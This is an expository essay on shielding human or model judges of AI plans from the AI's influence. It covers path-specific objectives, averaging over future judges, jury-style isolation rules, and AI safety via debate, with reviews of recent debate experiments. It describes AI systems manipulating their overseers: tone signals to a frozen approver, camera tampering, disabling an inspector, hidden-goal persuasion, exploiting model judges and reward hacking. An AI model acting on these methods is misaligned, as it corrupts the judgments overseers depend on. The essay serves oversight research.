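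The overseer also has to judge whether an action seems good without using its actual results. In a variant of the loan test, a frozen copy of the model made the final decision, and the outcome served as the approval for the summary. The model again learned to signal nationality through tone, this time to the frozen copy. Ignoring results is awkward for a harm panel, whose job is to look at outcomes. Applied strictly, the restriction would mean that the home-care panel couldn't use the success of plan C's own sensors as a reason to approve them, and would have to predict that they would work.

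MONA also gives up good strategies that nobody would have predicted. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated it badly. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could handle with better monitoring.

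### Scoring a plan as if the panel had not changed

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, provide a more general way to remove an influence incentive. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. People's political beliefs are one example, and a panel's standards would be another. The designer names the delicate parts, and the system scores each action *a* by

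$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}}$$

This is the total score if the system takes action *a* and then follows policy π, while the delicate part *Z* develops as it would have under a default action *ā*. The score still counts every other effect of *a*.

Their small example has an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path would earn 10, but someone is standing on the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent scores every plan as if the person were still there, so pushing them gains nothing and it takes the long path. It still takes the short path if the person falls in by accident, so it can respond to a clear path without having a reason to clear it.

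The advantage for a panel is that a designer can cut some causal paths and keep others. In the home-care diagram, the plan can affect the panel through the monthly reports, the panel's workload, its membership or the hospital's findings. Suppose the city cuts the first three paths and keeps the fourth. The system must then score plan B by the verdict of a panel that has seen the hospital's findings but none of the system's reports. If this panel has the same views as the accurately and independently informed panel, the system again picks plan C. By contrast, a counterfactual verdict allowed plan C only if somebody would have tested the sensors without the system.

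To calculate this score, though, the system has to predict how a panel would judge if it lived under plan C but had read none of plan C's reports. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single time step, experiments generally can't measure an effect along chosen paths without further assumptions. A designer with a good simulator can calculate the effect, but nobody has one for a city and its residents. Unusually, the home-care city could create such a panel by giving the judges the hospital's findings and keeping the reports from them.

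The 2022 paper shows that several other methods fit the same framework, including decoupled approval, frozen models and counterfactual verdicts. Each replaces something the action could affect with a version it couldn't. Their shared weakness is that removing the incentive makes the system safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrated the problem with a simulated recommender that showed ten types of article to ten types of user, who grew more interested in whatever they saw. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed the change in them without making the recommendations meaningfully less accurate. But preferences still changed, and did so somewhat even when the recommender picked articles at random. The researchers also tried moving recommenders between groups of users, so that none could benefit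 from having changed its own group. This slowed the change at first but increased it later, because it happened to make the recommenders more accurate, and an accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like.

A panel's standards may be just as unstable, because its members could get used to phone calls by living in a city where every grandmother gets them. This could happen even if the system never gains from their leniency.

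### Judges from a different future

One answer is to use judges who don't experience the plan's effects. Christiano and colleagues consider this in the 2021 report where a planner tampers with cameras. A planner that compares several actions has to predict the future that would follow each one, so people in one of these futures could judge another. If plan B makes people in its own future more lenient, its evaluation doesn't improve, because people in a different future judge it.

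Christiano and colleagues propose a way to choose whom to trust with questions that nobody today can answer. A person considers possible versions of herself tomorrow, along with other people, and picks whoever she would most trust to decide. She only has to judge near-term things, such as whether that version has eaten and is unhurt. The person she picks then chooses someone for the following day, and so on, until somebody knows enough to judge the distant future. They accept that small mistakes could accumulate along the way, but reply that people already run the same risk, since everyone's choices today affect who they will be tomorrow.

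The harder problem is influence that nobody in the chain would notice. In one example, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible to exist chooses a ten-second advertisement to show someone. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes his life to making them. He can look back over those five years and find nothing wrong with his reasoning.

But he could have watched many other advertisements, and beforehand he had no reason to prefer one to another. Suppose that after watching any of 999 others he would give a future full of paperclips 0 points out of 100, and that only the marketer's would lead him to give it 100. That future scores 100 if the version of him who saw the marketer's advertisement is the only judge, but 0.1 if we average the scores of all 1,000 versions. Nobody has to work out how the advertisement affects him, or even that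 it was manipulative. The method does rely on manipulative advertisements being rare enough that someone has to search for one.

Averaging need not discard what a judge learns, even if most versions of her haven't read an important study, because the proposal averages only over versions that she trusts equally. A member of the home-care panel would presumably trust a version of herself who has read the hospital's test of the sensors more than one who hasn't, so she can give the informed version all the weight. She has no such preference between versions who read the same facts in a different order, so the method averages over them. The method is weaker when she can't tell in advance what will matter. If only a few versions ever meet a client with dementia who is terrified of the sensors, and today's member wouldn't think to favour them, the other versions will outweigh their objection.

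Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample of their own. Suppose breathing anything other than the air people are adapted to drives them mad, too gradually for an observer to notice. If a system considers normal air and nine other mixtures of gases, averaging gives more weight to the nine mad versions of people than to the sane one. Averaging treats an exceptional result the same way whether it arises because someone manipulated the judge or because good judgment depends on exceptional conditions.

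They suggest starting from the average but allowing an argument to override it, for example, that one situation most resembles the conditions people are adapted to. They reject a rule that favours whatever would happen by default, because the default could include manipulation by someone else. For a panel, the equivalent conditions might be enough sleep, enough time and colleagues who are free to disagree. These conditions may be rare among all those a planner could arrange, so the designer should require them instead of averaging over the alternatives.

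I find the paperclip argument convincing within its scope, but no one could build this system yet. The 2021 report calls it a best guess that needs much more work. The system would have to answer questions about futures that never happen, including what would have happened if another person or AI system had chosen differently. The people in one future may also care about different things from the people in the future they are judging, which would make them poor judges of what has harmed those people.

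### A judge who exists only in a definition

An older proposal uses a hypothetical judge rather than one in a real future. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to specify a goal precisely enough for a machine to pursue. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for defining a goal through a process that works out what is good, instead of stating what is good. Here the process is the judge's deliberation, for which she has as much time as she likes and practically unlimited computing power. The system's goal is to score well by whatever standard she would settle on. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution, but he thought it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences.

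One objection is that the system might influence even a hypothetical judge, to whom it can't send reports, because she may decide to study it. Before settling on a standard, she would want to know what the system would do with it, and with enough computing power she could run a copy of the system's program to find out. The copy behaves as the real system would, so the real system's way of choosing affects what she sees. A system that understood this might behave well in her tests only under standards that are easy to satisfy, so that she chooses one of those.

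A defender can reply that the judge should deliberate without input from the system and without running the program. A definition could require this, but she would lose her best test of whether a standard is safe. Even if she only reasoned about the system, correct reasoning would lead her to the same conclusions about its behavior as running it would.

This kind of influence is much less likely than influence through a year of monthly reports, because the system would have to predict her thinking in considerable detail. A more immediate problem is that the system can only estimate what she would decide, as with any hypothetical judge. She is also very unlike any real person, and someone who had thought alone for thousands of years might reach conclusions we would have good reason to distrust.

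### Working conditions for a real panel

Courts have long tried to shield jurors from private influence while letting them hear evidence. Judges commonly tell jurors not to research the case, not to discuss it with outsiders, and to report anyone who approaches them. A court may also house the jury in a hotel. Jurors still hear from people who want to persuade them, but in open court, where the other side can object and a record is kept.

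The home-care city could adopt similar rules for each route by which the system might reach its panel.

| Route | Rule | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Private contact | Members report any approach, and the city records everything the system sends | Influence through relatives, neighbours or the news |
| Monthly reports | The city fixes the layout and the list of topics before the system chooses a plan | Misleading figures, if the system also collects the data |
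| Membership | The city draws members by lot and keeps their names from the system | Clues from public records |
| Workload | A clerk sets the order of cases and a maximum for each session | Plans so complicated that members can't read them properly |
| Family ties | Nobody judges a plan that affects their own relatives | Nothing through this route, but the panel loses people who know the service well |
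| Past verdicts | The system learns only whether a plan passed, and can submit only a few plans a year | A little information about the panel with every answer |

The rule about past verdicts is easy to overlook, but it matters because a system that can submit unlimited plans can keep rewording them until one passes, without ever contacting the panel. Twenty pass-or-fail answers can distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰), so even a series of bare yes-or-no verdicts can reveal a lot about what a panel lets through.

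Two cities could also exchange panels. Judges from a city without the system would read accurate records of what happened under plan B, which they wouldn't have got used to. This would be a practical version of asking people in one future to judge another. It wouldn't help if both cities used the same software, and outsiders might miss harms that are obvious to residents.

Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting the process that produces rewards to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable system may find a way around most defences. They would rather design systems that gain nothing by bypassing those defences. Christiano and colleagues have a similar worry about sending a human inspector to check whether the cameras are accurate. In the worst case, the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

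This is a good reason not to rely on the table alone, but it doesn't make the rules useless. A system with no incentive to influence the panel can still do so by accident, as the recommender did with its users. Keeping the panel away from the system's reports prevents some of those accidents. The barriers are also more likely to hold if the system has nothing to gain by breaking them.

### What isolated judges still have to learn

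Even an isolated panel needs evidence about the clients. For plan B, the city can gather this evidence without the system. Suppose six clients in a hundred fell and waited more than two hours for help, and inspectors visit clients chosen at random. The chance that they meet none of those who waited is 29% if they visit 20 clients and 4.5% if they visit 50. The city has to draw the names itself and keep them secret until the visits, or the system could send extra help to the people on the list.

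The city can also use a lottery, instead of the system, to choose which clients the panel hears about. Suppose 40% of clients are worse off under a plan and each monthly report describes five clients. If the system picks them, it can pick five who are not worse off. If the city draws them at random, only about 8% of reports will leave out everyone who is worse off. This is another form of decoupling, because the system still chooses the plan but no longer chooses whom the panel hears about.

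These methods work for harms that a visitor can recognise. They don't help much when only the system has the relevant information, or when its plans are too complicated for people to follow. In the 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that protects a diamond by operating a vault full of machinery. The diamond's owner can see a diamond on the camera but can't tell from the AI's actions whether it is real. Judges from another future would be in the same position, because they know about the future they are judging only from the system's predictions. Christiano and colleagues therefore make the whole proposal depend on getting honest answers from the system, which is the problem their report poses but does not solve.

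Training methods have the same gap. Uesato and colleagues assume that the supervisor's uncorrupted approval is accurate, but they note that decoupling may make accurate approval harder to give, because the supervisor has to imagine the results of an action that nobody took. If the supervisor asks the system what those results would be, the system is again supplying the information used to judge it.

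The city could give the panel the system's complete records instead of a summary, so that the system couldn't choose what to emphasize. But nine residents can't read the logs of 10,000 visits, so they would need help finding the parts that matter. One proposal, called debate, gives that job to a second AI system that argues against the first.

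## Informing the judges through debate

Somebody has to choose which parts of the logs the home-care panel sees. If the system chooses, it can put the falls in an appendix. A city official could write the summary instead, but might not know where in the logs to look. In a debate, a second AI system searches the same logs for whatever the first left out, and the panel hears from both.

### How a debate works

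Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, designed debate as a game for training AI systems:

1. Two systems, which can be copies of one model, receive a question.
2. Each gives an answer. The answers can be the same.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information.
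5. One system's gain is the other's loss, and training makes each better at winning.

Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither has a reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears nothing about beaches or air fares, because a strong debater uses its best available point each time. A short debate between strong debaters is therefore also evidence about the many arguments they didn't use.

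The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers, but the same approach works for late visits. Suppose the home-care system claims that 20 of last month's 10,000 visits were more than two hours late, when the true number is 300. The challenger makes it divide the 20 between the first 5,000 visits and the rest. Because the total is false, at least one of the two smaller numbers is also false, and the challenger points to it. They then split that half in the same way, and after at most 14 halvings they disagree about a single visit, which an inspector can check. The panel only has to add up small numbers and read the inspector's finding.

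Irving and colleagues also prove a theorem in which a simple program *H* replaces the human judge. *H* has to decide in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. With a debate to read, *H* can settle any question *q* whose answer is yes exactly when

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1$$

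In words, Alice can choose an opening statement *x*₀, and then a response to each of Bob's replies, so that *H* decides in her favour whatever Bob says. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially with the size of the problem, debate covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Without debaters, *H* could answer only the problems it can solve by itself, which appear to be much easier.

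The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that *H* is a fixed program suited to the problem. The debaters choose what *H* reads, but they can't change how *H* works. A human panel may not be suited to the problem, and the debaters may be able to change how it judges.

### Winning by changing the judges

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) writes the payoffs as probabilities. If Alice follows strategy *a* and Bob follows *b* on question *x*, and *V* is the judge's decision, their expected payoffs are

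$$\mathbb{P}[V(x,a,b)=1] \quad\text{and}\quad 1-\mathbb{P}[V(x,a,b)=1]$$

Anything that makes a decision in Alice's favor more likely raises her payoff. With human judges, this includes flattering them or tiring them out, as well as giving them better evidence. The challenger also has an incentive to influence the judges. If it wins whenever the panel calls a plan harmful, it gains by making members nervous about machines in bedrooms, and the panel could reject plan C for no good reason.

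Irving and colleagues reply that if Alice tries to manipulate the judge, Bob can win by pointing it out. They also suggest keeping statements short to leave less room for manipulation. But Bob has to notice the trick and be able to explain it, and the judge has to care. Suppose a trick raises Alice's chance of winning by 10 percentage points if it works, and lowers it by 20 if Bob exposes it and the judge responds. Manipulation then helps Alice on average if exposure succeeds less than a third of the time. If Bob notices and explains half the tricks and the judge responds to half of his complaints, exposure succeeds a quarter of the time, and Alice gains an average of 2.5 points per trick.

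Misleading arguments can still sway judges when an opponent argues the other side. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people written debates about detective stories, in which one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to include padding, jargon, logical fallacies or a misleading emphasis on early information. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers gave the tricks to the right side as often as to the wrong one, so the shift did not favour the truth.

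The figure probably overstates the effect of an average trick, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had already swayed at least one AI judge. They also left the opponent's text unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out the trick. Only 30% of participants could say afterwards which side had used one. Of those, 48% had sided with the debater who used it, compared with 63% of the other participants. This suggests that pointing out tricks could help, although the participants who noticed them may just have been more careful readers.

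### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An honest challenger can also lose without any manipulation. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that an argument contains a mistake but neither can find it.

The standard example uses a number that is the product of two enormous primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them would take far too long, so he can't tell which of her ten claims to attack. A home-care system could likewise base its case for plan B on thousands of separate estimates of how likely each client is to fall. The challenger might be sure that the total is too low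 but unable to identify any wrong estimate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim, and a human judges the last one. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she got its direction right.

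If one of ten claims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can say that each is 90% likely to be true but that they are not all true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw she can't locate herself.

The drawback is that Alice can also lose with a correct argument if it isn't stable. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, for some modest number ρ. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it. If two thirds of the studies do, ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 do, one mistaken study overturns the conclusion, and ρ is 50. The argument for a plan that stays only just within a safety limit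 could be unstable even if every step is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their procedure provides no way to distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. In July 2026 they corrected the definition of stability after finding an error in their earlier main theorem.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler procedure for the same class of problems. Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks one of her smaller claims at random, weighted so that he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one if her main claim is false. With ρ = 4 and three levels of claims, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in each run, so 191 runs would give at least a 95% chance of exposing it. But honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whereas the 2025 guarantee holds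 only on average.

Both papers represent human judgment as an oracle, a function that returns a fixed yes or no to each question. Li and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, no other procedure for these problems can be substantially more efficient. The theorems show how to find a false claim by asking a judge few questions, but they assume that the debaters can't change the judge's answers. A year of reassuring reports could change a human judge's answers.

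### "What will happen?" and "Is that harm?"

A debate about what will happen has a right answer. If one system predicts that two clients in a hundred will fall and wait more than two hours for help, and the other predicts six, the city can count how many do. It can also measure how often the more accurate debater wins, and drop the procedure if that is only half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) recommends training judges with continuous feedback on their accuracy, which is possible for questions like these.

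If the panel's verdict defines harm, whichever side wins a debate about whether six such falls are harmful is right by definition. The city can't tell whether the better case or the better speaker persuaded the panel. It has the same problem if it treats the verdict as evidence of harm, because it still has nothing to compare the verdict with. Irving and colleagues expected doubts of this kind, and noted that someone could believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs but not for complex moral questions.

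The city can therefore use debate for the first question and keep the debaters away from the second:

1. Before the system proposes any plans, the panel lists what it wants to know about each one.
2. The two AI systems debate those facts, and people independent of both check the points that remain in dispute.
3. The city writes the results down as findings, in a fixed format.
4. The panel reads the findings and decides whether they describe harm, without hearing from either system.

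For plan B, the debaters might narrow their disagreement to whether clients who live alone answer the phone after a fall, which old emergency records can settle. The panel then reads that six clients in a hundred will wait more than two hours, and that some will miss meals. If these findings inform the panel as well as accurate, independent evidence would, the panel calls the plan harmful with probability 55%, and the plan fails. For plan C, the debaters disagree about whether the sensors miss falls. Once the hospital's test has settled that, the probability that the panel calls the plan harmful is 4%, so the plan passes and the system picks it.

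The city has to ask factual questions about falls and meals rather than the panel's future verdicts. "Will the panel call plan B harmful a year from now?" is a factual question, but if the city lets the system send its monthly reports, the true answer is probably no, and two honest debaters would agree on it.

The city also can't check every forecast. It can count clients' falls only under the plans it carries out, so it never finds out whether the debaters were right about the plans it rejected. It can still score the debaters on the smaller disputes, such as how many clients answered the phone last winter.

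### Can a city separate facts from values?

An objector can say that no line separates questions of fact from value judgments. Answering yes to "Were clients neglected?" both describes events and condemns them. Even "How many waited more than two hours?" rests on a judgment that two hours is the point that matters. The list of questions is also selective, so a panel that asks about falls but not loneliness will get a true but misleading picture. Plan B's reports have the same fault, even though every figure in them is correct.

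This is right, but the city can manage without a perfect line if it asks questions that people who disagree about harm would agree on how to check. For example, it could ask how long a nurse takes to arrive after a fall, rather than whether anyone is neglected. The findings can give the whole range of waiting times, so that members can apply their own cut-offs. To deal with omissions, either debater could propose an additional fact, and the panel could add it to the list for every plan. The challenger would then have a reason to bring up loneliness if the planner had left it out.

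Debate will still miss some harm. Clients who have got used to seeing nobody may tell a surveyor they are content, and both debaters could report this accurately. People's loyalties also affect what they accept as fact, so panel members with strong views about the city's spending may doubt figures that embarrass their side. It would be safer to have a separate group decide factual disputes, because the city could then test that group's accuracy without testing anybody's values.

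### How well human judges do

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes the main early experiment with current types of AI system, which used a reading test. AI debaters could read a science-fiction story, while the judges saw only the debaters' arguments about it. Judges became more accurate as the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. But when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which might be wrong, greater persuasiveness made judges less accurate. The home-care system's monthly reports resemble that single adviser's arguments.

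Two later experiments used questions on which people already had opinions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources and answering the judge's questions. In others, one copy argued for a side chosen at random.

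Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked 507 people about little-known developments in science and technology. They asked each person for their general belief about a topic and recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, limited to 100 words per turn.

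| Experiment | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the single adviser did the most damage when it argued for the wrong answer and the judge had started with the right one. In about half of those 140 sessions, the judge gave up the correct answer. Debate helped people with either set of views, but it was clearly better than a single adviser only for those with mainstream views.

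In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the people who read debates had started 10 points behind the others, so part of their improvement may be catching up. With about a hundred people in each condition, the 9-point difference at the end could be due to chance. A score of 57.6% is also poor on a question with two possible answers. If nine judges were each right that often, independently of one another, their majority would be right about 68% of the time. Real judges who have read the same debate will tend to make the same mistakes, so their majority would probably be right less often than that.

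Carro and colleagues found that combining the individual answers of small groups of judges raised accuracy after a debate to 62.5%, or to 65.3% when they gave confident judges more weight. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy. A city could therefore collect its fact-finders' votes before they talk to each other.

Debate improved judgment in both experiments, but not enough to rely on a single session for a serious decision. The questions were contested, but each had a correct answer. Neither experiment tested whether debate improves people's judgments about what is harmful, and it's hard to see how an experiment could test this without a standard of harm to score those judgments against.

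### When a model replaces the panel

A guardrail that checks every action can't wait for nine residents, so a designer may train a model to judge debates in their place. Models have an advantage on checkable questions because they often know more than the residents. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a model to judge mathematical answers and told it to ignore persuasive language. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper gave the first evidence that training through debate makes systems less likely to earn high scores without doing the intended task. They add that debaters in another recent experiment learned to exploit their model judge.

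Debate doesn't reliably make model judges more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' tests, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with conflicting starting beliefs had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found that debate offered model judges little reliable benefit over answering directly, unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

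*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that in 14 of 20 test conditions, at least 70% of the model judge's errors were wrong answers it accepted rather than right answers it rejected. A harm predicate with the same tendency would mostly err by letting bad plans through.

Legal cases can be used to test a model on questions that have no agreed answer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed. They had stronger and weaker AI advocates write arguments for each side, and measured how much a model's decision depended on which advocate it read. They point out that a good judge has to be open to argument without simply siding with the better advocate. They also found that a model's apparent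 persuadability changes when it reads two advocates instead of one, so a test with a single persuader is a poor guide to how the model will judge a debate.

A city could run the same test on a model that stands in for its panel, or on the panel itself. If replacing a skilled advocate with a clumsy one changes the verdict from "harmful" to "harmless" on the same facts, the verdict depends partly on the advocate's skill. A judge who passes the test may still be wrong, since a judge who ignores all arguments would also pass.

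### An assistant that warns the judge

A third AI system could watch for tricks that the challenger misses. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, had 120 people make decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, while talking to an AI. In half of the conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with the highest fee. For some participants, a second model monitored the conversation and privately warned them of possible manipulation, but it couldn't block anything.

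Warnings cut the manipulative AI's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%, even though the model giving them was weaker than the one it watched. They also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to follow an honest AI to the right decision. In the hiring task, for example, the warning model sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation.

A home-care panel would have a similar problem if warnings led it to distrust good evidence for plan C. An assistant that read only the monthly reports on plan B might find nothing wrong, because they contain no lies or pressure. It would need the logs to see that the reports had obscured the falls. Private advice also creates a new way to influence the judges, so the city should put every warning on the record, where both debaters can answer it.

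### Rules for the debate

Both debaters should have the same space. Liu and colleagues tested four tricks, and padding had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, although the sample was too small to confirm the effect of any one trick. A strict word limit also removes much of the advantage that AI systems get from producing more claims than people can check.

The speaking order should be random, or half the judges should read the debate in each order. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so differences between the stories may explain some of the gap. Debaters can also write their statements at the same time, as they did in Carro and colleagues' experiment.

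A written record prevents a debater from changing its story. Irving and colleagues tested this by having an honest and a dishonest debater take turns revealing six pixels of a handwritten digit to a program that had to identify it. The honest debater won 74.4% of the time when the liar could keep its options open, and 88.9% when the liar had to name its false digit at the start. The city can also record each judge's opinion after every statement. If the judges are still siding with whoever spoke last when the debate ends, they haven't reached a stable conclusion and the city shouldn't rely on their vote.

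The debaters in that game could choose which pixels to show, but they couldn't fake any. A debate about home care also needs evidence that the debaters can't fake, such as hospital records or visits by inspectors. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, participants who cited physical evidence for their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who cited other reasons, such as motive.

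Telling the judges to look things up isn't enough. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had 106 freelancers use online research to check an AI's answers to questions on law, surgery and an invented language. Afterwards, the freelancers were more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong. An inspector can avoid simply confirming a debater's answer by counting the falls before learning what either debater has claimed.
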